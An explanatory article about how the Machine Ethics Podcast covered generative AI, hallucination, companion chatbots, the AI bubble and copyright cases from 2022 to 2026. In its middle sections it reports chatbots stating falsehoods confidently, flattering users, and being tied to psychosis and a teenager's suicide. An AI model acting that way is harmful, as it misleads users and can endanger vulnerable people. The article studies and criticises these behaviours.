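# The Machine Ethics Podcast on Generative AI and Large Language Models, 2022 to 2026

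## What is the Machine Ethics Podcast, and when did generative AI reach it?

The Machine Ethics Podcast is an interview show about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Ben Byford, an AI ethics consultant, teacher and games designer in Bristol, England, has hosted it since March 2016, and he published episode 119 on 1 December 2026. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of such material. It became an everyday subject after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than six years after the show began. Several guests appeared on the show both before and after that release.

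### The host, the format and the audience

Byford came to AI ethics from web design. He worked mainly as a freelance web designer between 2009 and 2018, often as a go-between for developers and their clients, according to sour.studio's *124* (2025), the page for his guest appearance on another podcast. He has also run a co-working space for game developers, and by 2025 he spent most of his time on computer games and on writing and talking about AI ethics. His consultancy, Ethical by Design, advises organisations on the questions the show covers.

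Byford (2021), in *61. Welcome to the Machine Ethics podcast*, traced the show to his interest in AI, big data and automation in 2015. He wanted to learn from people who knew more than he did and to share some of what he learned. The first episode, on the testing of automated cars in Britain, came out on 8 March 2016. Much of that first year was about cars, and two lawyers came on to discuss driverless vehicles, their insurance and who pays after a crash. According to its "About" page, the podcast now covers technology ethics more broadly, with detours into work, the environment and current affairs.

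A normal episode is a conversation with one guest. In the feed for Byford's *Machine Ethics Podcast episodes*, the full-length interviews from mid-2025 to April 2026 run about 42 to 61 minutes. Byford generally opens by asking "What is AI?", and he also asks guests what excites and scares them about a future with AI. He has compiled the answers into bonus episodes: three on "What is AI?" (2019, 2021 and 2024), two on fears (2021 and 2024) and two on hopes (2021 and 2025). Around the turn of most years, he records a looser review of the past twelve months with a guest from the field.

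The podcast's audience is hard to measure because the counts on its episode pages cover only website plays and downloads, not listening through Spotify, YouTube or podcast apps. *2. AI future scenarios with Calum Chace* (Byford and Chace, 2016) had reached 3,327, while *104. Fostering morality with Dr Oliver Bridge* (Byford and Bridge, 2025) had reached 286. Episodes 51, 61, 73 and 84, released in between, range from 377 to 662. Older episodes have had longer to collect plays, so the lower counts for later ones don't necessarily mean the audience is shrinking. On Castbox, a podcast app, Byford's *Machine Ethics Podcast episodes* had 335 subscribers and 1,942 plays in March 2026. Some listeners also arrive by other routes, such as AIhub's *The Machine Ethics Podcast* (2023), a repost of episode 73 on a site about AI research. Even with a generous allowance for all this, it looks like a small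 specialist show.

### What the show covered before ChatGPT

The podcast took up very powerful AI three weeks after its first episode, when Byford and Calum Chace discussed possible futures for AI and the prospects for "friendly" AI, an older name for a superhuman system that would be safe for people. Chace had written a thriller about the first superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, and a non-fiction book on the same theme. The episode has no transcript, so the record shows which topics they discussed but not what they concluded.

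Four years later, in *40. AI alignment with Rohin Shah*, Gilburt and Shah (2020) discussed alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people actually want. Ben Gilburt, a technology writer, hosted in place of Byford. Rohin Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, best known for a weekly newsletter on alignment research. Their topics ranged from controlling future systems to extremism and the recommendation algorithms already in use. This episode has no transcript either.

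*51. AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021) is the fullest early treatment. Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, answered the opening question by calling AI "a moving target", because people apply the word to things computers have only just learned to do and drop it once those things work. Scheduling an airline's flights, for example, once counted as AI and no longer does. He then discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can act across a very wide range of tasks, and described generality as a matter of degree. The program Stockfish plays only chess, AlphaZero can learn chess, Go or shogi, and MuZero can also learn Atari games. On this view, an AGI is a system that can act in the physical world as these programs act in their games.

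People usually associate AI ethics with present harms such as bias, and AI safety with failures of control and large-scale harm, though the two fields overlap. Miles defined safety more broadly, to include privacy and fairness. He classified safety problems as near-term or long-term, and as accidents or misuse. A self-driving car crash is a near-term accident, and a company exploiting personal data is near-term misuse. His own concern was long-term accidents. He argued that nobody yet knew how to make an AGI do what anyone wanted, so for the moment it hardly mattered who had one.

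Byford raised a common sceptical objection, that the argument seemed to assume an intelligent system would have some drive of its own, when without one it would just sit idle. Miles replied that engineers already build this drive into agents, which are programs that choose actions to reach a goal. A chess program is an agent, and it can pursue checkmate without being conscious or wanting to survive. The danger is in specifying the wrong goal. If a designer asks for maximum human happiness, the best-scoring world might have everyone on a heroin drip. Miles called this the specification problem, and thought a capable enough system would probably achieve whatever goal it had, right or wrong.

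He also argued against dismissing such talk as science fiction. He granted that most science-fiction predictions fail, but said that every large prediction that did come true had sounded like science fiction beforehand, so sounding like it is no evidence against a claim. When human extinction became a mainstream news subject in 2023, Byford had already been discussing it on and off for seven years.

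Text generators had also come up on the Machine Ethics Podcast, as one research topic among many. Its episode list includes OpenAI's GPT-2 among the topics of episode 31, in May 2019, and its successor GPT-3 in the review of 2020. In March 2021 Byford and the scholar Damien Williams asked whether people should fear that GPT-3 would take their jobs. That August a guest from the non-profit Partnership on AI discussed how OpenAI had handled the disclosure of GPT-2. The company had held back the full version for some months for fear of misuse.

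### What a large language model does, and what changed in November 2022

GPT-2, GPT-3 and the models behind ChatGPT are large language models (LLMs), which predict text. Developers start with an enormous collection of writing, the training data, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They feed the model a stretch of tokens, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, then moves on to the next stretch of text.

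After a very large number of these corrections, the model can write. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it predicts an end. To predict well, it has to learn a great deal about grammar, facts and styles of argument. But nothing in this stage of training checks whether a sentence is true, and much of what guests later said about errors stems from this.

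A model at this stage only continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers therefore train it further on sample answers written by people and on people's rankings of alternative answers. OpenAI did both for ChatGPT. Later systems can also search the web, use software tools and work through a problem at length before answering, but they still generate text by predicting tokens.

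ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 widened access to the technology more than it changed the underlying technique. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, mainly to programmers and firms that built products on it. ChatGPT was a free web page with a text box, and it kept track of the conversation, so a user could object or ask for another version. The BTLJ Podcast, from a law journal at Berkeley, said that one month after its release ChatGPT had over 100 million users, but the episode misdates the release to December, so the timing is only a rough guide. The Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics Podcast listed jobs, privacy and copyright among the worries that followed, and found that responses tended towards extremes of optimism and pessimism. Science Friday reported that in the same week of February 2023, Google unveiled a rival called Bard and Microsoft announced plans to put ChatGPT into its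 search engine, Bing.

### The arrival, and the annual reviews

Byford published episode 72 on 16 December 2022, sixteen days after ChatGPT's release. His guest, Mitchel Ondili, talked about a public register of algorithms that affect people's lives, and the listed topics don't include ChatGPT. Byford may well have recorded the episode before the release, and there is no transcript to check.

ChatGPT first appears among the podcast's topics in episode 73, on 1 February 2023, nine weeks after the chatbot's release. In this episode, Byford reviewed 2022 with Olivia Gambelin, an AI ethicist who runs the firm Ethical Intelligence (the episode page spells her name "Gamblin"). The transcript is machine-made and does not mark who is speaking, but the context usually makes it clear. Byford and Gamblin (2023), in *73. 2022 in review with Olivia Gamblin*, treated text and image generators as one subject,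 generative AI, and Byford said that it felt as if the field had "suddenly just exploded" over the past year. They discussed images first. Byford explained that a user could now request the Mona Lisa smoking a cigarette and get an attempt at it, because the model had been trained on captioned pictures of such things. He had already tried the image generator Midjourney for an event poster, which led them to discuss copyright.

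Gambelin said that her training as an ethicist had taught her to look for flaws first, and that she was making herself start by asking what good a technology might do. She first reacted to the models with admiration, then asked what data went into them and what people would use them for. She said the next issue of her firm's magazine would be about generative AI. The subject therefore reached the show as much through pictures as through the chatbot, and people who already worked on AI ethics were changing their plans because of it.

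The emphasis changed in the later annual reviews. Byford and Rudolph (2024) spent much of *84. Review of 2023 with Karin Rudolph* on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's future. Byford described 2022 as the year when generative AI was "seeping out of the academic sphere into the public sphere" and called 2023 "the year of existential risk". In episode 96, the review of 2024, he and Rudolph turned to AI agents, which are systems that act towards a goal with little human direction, and to AI search, disinformation and a possible plateau in LLMs. In episode 107, the review of 2025, Byford and the sociologist Lisa Talia Moretti discussed AI slop (low-quality generated content published with little human editing), explicit material from the chatbot Grok, and the fight against new data centres.

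Guests' answers to Byford's opening question also changed. In 2021, Miles had explained AI with flight schedules and board games. Rudolph, a consultant in Bristol with a background in sociology, preferred to call AI a socio-technical system, meaning that it and society shape each other. But what she called the boring technical definition was about large language models and predicting what comes next.

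Between the reviews, generative AI came up in a growing range of episodes, though the podcast still covered other subjects. In 2023 it came up mostly in episodes on art, design and creative work. The hundredth episode, in May 2025, was about AI and the environment, and later that year Byford released interviews on automated coding, the AI "bubble" and companion chatbots. Episodes in 2026 covered intelligence explosions, education and AI jargon. Interviews on other subjects in these years included ones about the legal rights of nature and computing with clumps of living brain cells. For several recent episodes, including 109 and 113 to 115, the only written record is the show notes, which list topics but not anyone's arguments.

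### How the site sorts its episodes

Byford's site also groups episodes into playlists. On the Machine Ethics Podcast's *Playlists* page, as it stood on 5 January 2026, "Generative AI" and "Existential risk" had six episodes each:

| Playlist | Episodes on 5 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | 80, 82, 85, 95, 96, 102 |
| Existential risk | 2, 40, 60, 79, 80, 84 |

All the episodes listed under "Generative AI" came out after ChatGPT's release, while half of those under "Existential risk", including the episodes with Chace and Shah, came out before it. The only episode on both lists is number 80, an interview with Sarah Brin about art.

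The Machine Ethics Podcast's playlists are a poor guide to where generative AI or existential risk was discussed. Episode 73, where ChatGPT first comes up, is missing from "Generative AI" and is filed under "Philosophy" and "Consciousness". The Miles interview is missing from "Existential risk", although the accidents that worried Miles most are the standard example of that risk. The episodes seem to be filed loosely, and the tags are no more reliable. On 26 August 2026, the *Pages tagged* listing for ChatGPT held only episode 73. The existential-risk playlist has kept growing, and its *Playlist* page had eight entries by 22 May 2026. The new ones were that spring's interviews with the film-maker James Barrat and the marketer and podcaster Dietmar Fischer.

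## What did the host and guests say about errors, trust and hype?

### False answers

Hallucination, where a model presents false or invented output as fact, came up on the Machine Ethics Podcast in the same episode as ChatGPT. AIhub's summary of the conversation with Gambelin lists "chatGPT and when it breaks down" and factual "truth" in text models among the topics. Fifteen months later, Alex Shvartsman, a science-fiction writer and translator from Brooklyn, was blunter in *AI fictions with Alex Shvartsman* (Byford and Shvartsman, 2024). He said that a model aims to approximate what the user is looking for, not to be accurate, "and so they will lie very confidently", and that the user then has to take out the lies and put in the right information. The transcript doesn't label its speakers, but the remark refers to the introduction Shvartsman wrote for his anthology of stories about AI and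 art, which suggests he is the speaker.

Byford came to a similar view by comparing chatbots with search engines. In *2024 in review with Karin Rudolph and Ben Byford* (Byford and Rudolph, 2024), he said a chatbot will mostly return something rather than indicate that it doesn't understand. Rudolph described that something as "the most likely result." Google shows many links and marks the paid ones, but a chatbot gives one answer, and Byford worried that an advertiser could pay to shape it without the user noticing. Rudolph thought chatbots would need "sponsored" labels too, or a request for a hotel might only ever turn up two or three big chains.

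Training by prediction leads to false statements. Suppose a little-known chemist's birthday appears once in the training data. The model has learned from millions of other biographies that a date follows "was born on", but one appearance may not be enough for it to learn which date. The model then assigns some probability to many dates, and the software picks one. The resulting sentence is as fluent as a true one, and nothing in it shows that the date was a guess.

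Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, turned this into a theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They showed that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes at sorting true statements from false ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, have no pattern behind them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to a model that has only been trained to predict text. The further training that turns it into a chatbot ought to help, but they argued that it often doesn't, because of how developers score models on tests.

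Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, which is more than zero, so developers who chase high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the average score only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a guess with an even chance of being right loses one point on average.

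Shvartsman and Rudolph therefore described the first stage of training well, but Byford was wrong to treat constant answering as part of how the technology works, because developers can change it. With the paper, OpenAI published results for two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. They got almost the same share right, 24% and 22%.

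Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of question. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Several answers they first marked wrong exposed mistakes in the human solutions. But a model can check a calculation as it goes and can't check a stranger's birthday that way, so a 2% error rate in physics is a poor guide to error rates in biographies or legal citations. Errors were still a topic on The Machine Ethics Podcast in July 2026, when its notes listed "AIs that know when they're wrong" for one episode and hallucinations and lack of trust for the next, though neither episode has a transcript.

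A single answer also makes it harder for people to practise judging sources. In *Companion AI with Giulia Trojano* (Byford and Trojano, 2025), Trojano, a competition lawyer who has also studied AI ethics at Cambridge, said that people using a search engine at least had to choose between links, and that some had learned at school how to spot a dodgy website. A chatbot gives them one convincing answer, sometimes with a fake link. Byford, playing devil's advocate, suggested that the old skill might no longer matter, and that the new one might be to ask the chatbot where it got its information and whether it was sure. Trojano replied that someone who knows no other way of finding things out can't tell whether a chatbot's source is any good.

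Her reply is sound, because the same model answers "are you sure?" by predicting more text. Web search, which OpenAI began adding to ChatGPT in October 2024, lets users open the pages an answer draws on, but they still have to judge whether those pages are reliable.

### Human words for machines

Shvartsman's phrase is an example of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thought, feeling or intention to a machine, because strictly speaking only someone who knows the truth and means to hide it can lie. Moretti objected to such language in *2025 wrap up with Lisa Talia Moretti & Ben Byford* (Byford and Moretti, 2026). She said that when ChatGPT displays the word "thinking", it is running a mechanical process of pattern matching and statistical probability. She said the same of "reasoning", the usual label for models that work through a problem at length before answering. In her view, such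 words give people a poor idea of what the tools can do and how much to trust them, which she put at "not very much".

She connected the habit to serious harm. She said some people had gone into psychosis through conversations with chatbots that they believed understood them, and some of these cases had ended in suicide or in a psychiatric hospital. Tim El-Sheikh, a biomedical scientist and AI entrepreneur, went further in *The AI Bubble with Tim El-Sheikh* (Byford and El-Sheikh, 2025), where he said research showed that hundreds of thousands of people had horrific mental health problems from generative AI. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. But many of those people may have been ill before they used ChatGPT.

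Byford agreed with Moretti about the danger but doubted that people could avoid the language. He said even "them" was almost the wrong word for chatbots. He wasn't surprised that systems trained on human writing sounded human.

Byford told Moretti that he gets "quite a lot of emails" from listeners who think they have found AGI, or a sentient being, in a chatbot. He said he was "super not convinced" because he understands the technology. Yet he admitted that there is no agreed measure of sentience, the capacity to feel, and wished for a meter that would settle the matter. His position is weaker than his tone suggests. Because a chatbot predicts text, it could claim to have feelings whether or not it had any, which makes the claim poor evidence but doesn't prove that the feelings are absent.

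Moretti recommended education in how the systems work and how to use them. Byford had given a talk on safeguarding that year and found the message awkward to teach, since it amounts to telling people to use a chatbot but not to become friends with it. El-Sheikh advised listeners not to fall for the praise ChatGPT gives. He had recently asked it something close to a yes-or-no question, and it had begun its answer by praising him for asking.

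### Companion chatbots

Some companies sell friendship outright, and Trojano's main example was Replika, an app that its makers advertise as a soulmate who is always there. She said the terms and conditions allow the company to alter the companion whenever it likes and give users no real ownership of their exchanges with it. The Italian data protection regulator investigated Replika because children could use it, and the company then removed erotic role-play, a feature it had been pushing users to pay for. Some users said their companions had been "lobotomized", and some moved to more explicit apps.

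Trojano had responded with a deliberately provocative proposal that if Replika promises a companion for life, it should let users download theirs before it changes the software or shuts down. She wanted the demand to make companies admit their real aim, which she believed was to make money from users' attention and data.

General chatbots can end up in the same role. Trojano mentioned the lawsuit over the death of a teenager who started using ChatGPT for homework and later discussed suicide with it. His family blames the chatbot for his death. She also asked why a homework assistant should talk about its childhood, as chatbots sometimes do. Such a remark is a hallucination, and it can also encourage users to treat the software as a person.

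She wouldn't condemn AI companions altogether. Some people who can't easily leave home find them comforting, but she thought nobody could say whether the comfort lasts until studies had followed users for years. She disliked the use of chatbots as a cheap substitute for youth clubs and other free places to meet that have closed.

When the episode was recorded in October 2025, two bills on the subject were awaiting a decision by California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The stricter one would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging self-harm. The other had lost the support of campaign groups after amendments weakened it. Ten days later Newsom vetoed the stricter bill and signed the weaker one.

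### Whether reasoning models reason

A guest on the show questioned whether machines could reason as humans do before "reasoning models" appeared. In *Work, wellness and creativity with Harriet Pellereau* (Byford and Pellereau, 2023), Pellereau, who runs a company that helps people change their digital habits, argued that computers can't reason to the same extent as humans because they lack emotion. She cited studies from the 1990s of patients who had become unable to make decisions after damage to the emotional regions of the brain. Byford suggested that machines might have a different kind of thinking. Pellereau took up the idea and added that freedom from emotion might even allow a form of logic that people can't manage.

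The brain studies support less than she first claimed. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described the best-known patients, who made disastrous choices in daily life but scored normally on intelligence tests. Their cases suggest that people need emotion to decide what matters to them, but don't show that anyone needs it to follow an argument.

Byford told Moretti that the new models could judge their "own homework", and said they began with a Chinese company's training method, evidently DeepSeek's from January 2025. But OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. To train a reasoning model, developers set it problems with answers that a program can check, have it write out long working, and reward the working that ends in the right answer. Moretti accepted that the results were better and contained fewer hallucinations, but insisted that "it's definitely not reasoning".

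If reasoning requires conscious understanding, she may be right, and no test score will settle it. If it means drawing a conclusion from premises by valid steps, the models now do it at the highest level. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) describes it as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

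In her argument about trust, Moretti worried that the word "reasoning" makes people overestimate these systems. It may well do so in a late-night conversation with a chatbot, but "pattern matching" can also mislead people by suggesting that the systems can't do things they have clearly done.

### The plateau

The guests' criticism of hype combined three claims: that LLMs had stopped improving, that they were of little use, and that investors would lose their money. Each could be true without the others, so each needs separate evidence.

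In December 2024, Byford asked Rudolph what would follow if the current type of model had gone about as far as it could. He said he was "really hoping that it hits a really hard plateau", because his main concern at the time was AI's environmental impact. Rudolph didn't claim to know whether it would. She mentioned smaller models and the possibility of refining the algorithms without adding ever more data and computing power. She said nobody would give up on AI even if progress slowed to small improvements, because people were only starting to use it at work.

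By November 2025 Byford hoped for a plateau and also had a reason to expect one. He told El-Sheikh that it seemed intuitively wrong to expect models to improve forever with more data and computing power, especially now that AI-generated text was getting into the training data. He compared the result to a snake eating itself, or an echo that slowly degrades. El-Sheikh said that there was "nothing new" in current AI and that AGI was not possible.

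Progress since then has not looked like a plateau. The models that Byford and Rudolph were discussing could not have produced the proofs and physics results of late 2026. Later evidence also supports Rudolph's guess about algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was less than outsiders had typically estimated. Byford may still be right that adding data and computing power alone would bring diminishing returns, but developers found other ways to improve the models.

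His environmental hope has fared badly too. Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) that the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities behind about three quarters of the increase. If Rudolph was right that use would keep spreading even after models plateaued, electricity demand could have kept rising anyway.

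### Use at work

Rudolph told people who called AI hype that much of the change was hidden. She had been reading *Co-Intelligence*, a book by the business professor Ethan Mollick, and described what some call shadow AI, the use of AI at work without telling the employer. Someone who used to spend two hours summarising a report can now finish in about ten minutes, including corrections. If they admit it, they risk losing the job or getting far more work, so they keep quiet. Byford thought a clear company policy would bring this into the open. Rudolph said managers can't write a useful policy until they know what their staff are doing, and staff are afraid to tell them. Byford still listed shadow AI as a topic in December 2026, in the notes for an interview with Carol Roderick about AI jargon.

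Shadow AI could keep large changes from being noticed, but it doesn't show how large they are. Some of the time saved may also be offset by extra work for other people. Moretti mentioned research on AI slop in offices, where people who receive poor generated work sometimes spend an hour or two fixing it.

El-Sheikh thought LLMs were "fantastic" as a way to talk to a computer and valued other kinds of AI in science, but he said companies weren't getting back what they spent on AI. He argued that firms replaced staff with AI because it was cheaper, not because it could do the job.

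Adir Ben-Yehuda, the podcast's clearest optimist, runs AutonomyAI, which sells software that writes the parts of a web application that users see and click on. In *Autonomy AI with Adir Ben-Yehuda* (Byford and Ben-Yehuda, 2025), he said that the software saved 70% of the work on a task at first and 90% by about the twentieth run, as its AI agents learned a customer's code and rewrote their own instructions. He offered no outside measurement to support these figures for his own product. He also called AI "deterministic", which is wrong for LLMs as people normally use them, since the same request can produce different text each time.

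Even so, he had little faith in AGI, expected the next few years to be hard for junior programmers, and had told his nine-year-old son to become a plumber. He compared AI to the industrial revolution, which he called horrendous at first and liberating later. Byford said after the interview that his own pessimism had probably been clear.

Events have favoured Ben-Yehuda on coding. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) described moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The gains reach beyond software. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. However, 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against 25% who said it had shrunk. When one stage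 of the work speeds up, the delay moves to the next, which may partly explain why El-Sheikh saw so little return. The claim that LLMs are of little use is now wrong, but saving time on a task may not improve a company's results.

### The money

El-Sheikh said an AI bubble began in late 2023. He had expected it to burst by the end of 2024, once investors noticed the costs, and he attributed its survival to Donald Trump's return to power and the money that followed. His new forecast was a partial collapse with government bailouts, then a much worse crash after Trump leaves office. He rejected the common argument that data centres, like railways, would stay useful after a crash, because their chips last three to five years. Companies that borrow to buy the chips, he said, could be left with worn-out equipment and the debt. He expected the chip maker Nvidia, which sells to everyone, to come through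 unharmed.

Moretti pointed to circular investment, in which technology companies invest in one another. If a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, the chip maker's sales rise without any new money from outside. Byford returned to the subject in October 2026 with David Gerard, a long-standing critic of cryptocurrency. That episode has no transcript. Its notes list bubble economics, the pricing of AI services, who is making the money and possible uses for empty data centres, but they don't include Gerard's conclusions.

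Byford ended the El-Sheikh episode by asking anyone listening in the future to write in and say what happened. A year later, the spending is much larger. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the increase over 2025 at 77%. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that by October 2026 five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, some of it unrelated to AI. The building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

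Falling prices make the outcome harder to predict. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. This weakens El-Sheikh's claim that AI is too expensive to offer to everyone the way a search engine is. But companies also have to recover the cost of their chips while the price of what those chips produce falls rapidly, so customers could benefit greatly from AI while many investors lose money. El-Sheikh's first date for the crash was wrong, and his second can't be tested until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

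## What did guests say about creative work and copyright?

Artists complained that developers had trained generative AI models on their work without permission, and that the output would put them out of work. They usually made the two complaints together. After a generated picture won a state art fair, Anders Sandberg, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, reported that artists were calling such images "a form of automated plagiarism that threatens their livelihood".

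The complaint that models are trained on stolen work needs a different remedy from the complaint that they put artists out of work. A model trained entirely on licensed pictures could still replace an illustrator. Guests on the Machine Ethics Podcast often moved from one complaint to the other without noting the change. American copyright law does connect them, though, because judges ask whether copying a work harms the market for it.

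### Training without permission

Byford ran into the first problem while making his event poster. In *2022 in review with Olivia Gamblin* (Byford and Gamblin, 2023), he said that Midjourney's picture would have been good enough, except that it had something like a signature at the bottom. He couldn't tell whether the model had more or less reproduced one person's picture or had learned to add a signature there. He drew his own version, using the generated one as a starting point. Gambelin hadn't heard of this happening before, and she too worried about taking the work of an artist she didn't know.

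Byford's second explanation is more likely. An image generator learns which features tend to occur together, so if many paintings have a scrawl in the corner, it will tend to add one. The mark suggests that the training data included signed work, but it doesn't show that the model copied a particular picture. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had told *Forbes* in 2022 that the company hadn't sought artists' consent.

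Gambelin thought artists should write the new copyright rules, because the training data was often somebody's life's work. She saw a model as its engineers' art form, but said this gave them no right to decide what happened to other people's art. She also rejected the idea of an "AI artist" earning millions, because the money would go to a company that had benefited from both the coders and the artists. She said that if she were a famous painter and people could request pictures in her style, she ought to have some copyright in that style.

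Copyright currently protects a particular picture or text, not a style. A right to own a style would let established artists sue younger human artists who learned from them. Her case is stronger as a complaint about copying during training. Byford, playing devil's advocate, said that artists who had a say would probably keep their work out of the datasets. He also suggested that people might not need to generate so many images if it were easier to find ones they could legally use. His introduction to the episode lists paying artists to appear in training sets among the topics.

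Outside the show, Hongsdusit (2024) interviewed Dorothy Gambrell in *What happens when your art is used to train AI*. Gambrell had drawn the web comic *Cat and Girl* for nearly 25 years. When she learned that her work was in a dataset used to train Midjourney, she drew a comic about it called "4,000 of My Closest Friends". On another podcast, Ethics Untangled, Trystan Goetze, who teaches engineering ethics at Cornell, argued that image generators steal artists' labour, a moral claim that could be right even if every court found the training lawful.

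The usual reply is that human artists also learn by looking at other people's work, without needing a licence. The main disagreement is over how much it matters that an image generator, unlike a student, can produce thousands of pictures a day and be sold to millions of customers. Two American judges were later divided on this question.

Guy Gadney runs Charisma.ai, which uses AI to build interactive stories and powered a game based on John Wyndham's novel *The Kraken Wakes*. The notes for *New forms of story telling with Guy Gadney* (Byford and Gadney, 2024) list copyright infringement, the data used in LLMs and "an unprecedented redistribution of wealth away from the cultural industries". The episode's page has no transcript, so the notes show only that he and Byford discussed these topics. Similarly, the Machine Ethics Podcast's notes for a panel that Byford hosted in May 2025 show only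 that the panel discussed "copyright in the age of LLMs" and AI's impact on the creative industries.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, two days before Byford recorded his review of the year. In *Review of 2023 with Karin Rudolph* (Byford and Rudolph, 2024), Rudolph said the newspaper objected to people getting for free what its subscribers pay for. She thought the case could lead many other people and organisations to demand payment. She and Byford also recalled that Getty Images, the picture agency, had sued the maker of an image generator, but could not remember that it was Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion.

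Rudolph had read speculation about a deal that would let subscribers read the Times through ChatGPT, but she doubted it would happen. Byford thought search was the bigger opportunity. He said that if a language model replaced Google as the place where people look things up, its owner would hardly need any other business. Such a change would hurt a newspaper even if the model never reproduced an article, because readers who get the news from a chatbot have less reason to visit the paper's site.

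### Whether the lawsuits went far

In April 2024 Shvartsman, the science-fiction writer and translator, told Byford that he didn't expect the lawsuits to "go very far". He predicted that countries would disagree about whether training infringes copyright, and that companies would train their models wherever it was legal. He recognised this plan from 1980s cyberpunk novels, in which corporations use "digital havens" to do what other countries forbid.

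By then there were already several lawsuits. The Creative Penn (2023), a podcast for authors, had reported a class action by three artists against Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DreamUp. The companies' main defence is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Music is Everywhere. Is it Legal?*, the composer Ed Newton-Rex rejects this defence and says that training AI on work without a licence is theft. He had built a music generator at Stability AI, and left because the company trained AI this way.

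American judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the kind of work copied, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. A use with a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to be judged fair. AI companies argue that they copy books to learn patterns in language, not to give people the books to read. Authors reply that the resulting model competes with them.

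Judge William Alsup accepted most of the companies' argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025. Three authors had sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over the use of their books. Alsup held that training was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off their bindings and scan them. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library.

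Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The payment is for pirating the books, not for training on them. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought one copy of each book and scanned it would owe the authors nothing more.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. He reasoned that a model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little effort, which could destroy the market for the originals, so he thought training without permission would often be unlawful. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued had offered hardly any evidence of such harm. If later judges follow him, companies' right to train on books will depend partly on whether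 AI can replace the writers.

The judgment in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, given in London in November 2025, supported Shvartsman's point about geography. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided that the model was not an "infringing copy", since it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had put Getty's watermark on generated pictures, much as Midjourney had put a signature on Byford's poster. That December, Getty received permission to appeal the decision on infringing copies.

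A week later, a Munich court reached a different conclusion in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that this counted as copying. The facts differed, since the models could produce the lyrics almost word for word in answer to simple requests, but the courts also disagreed about whether a trained model can contain a copy of a work.

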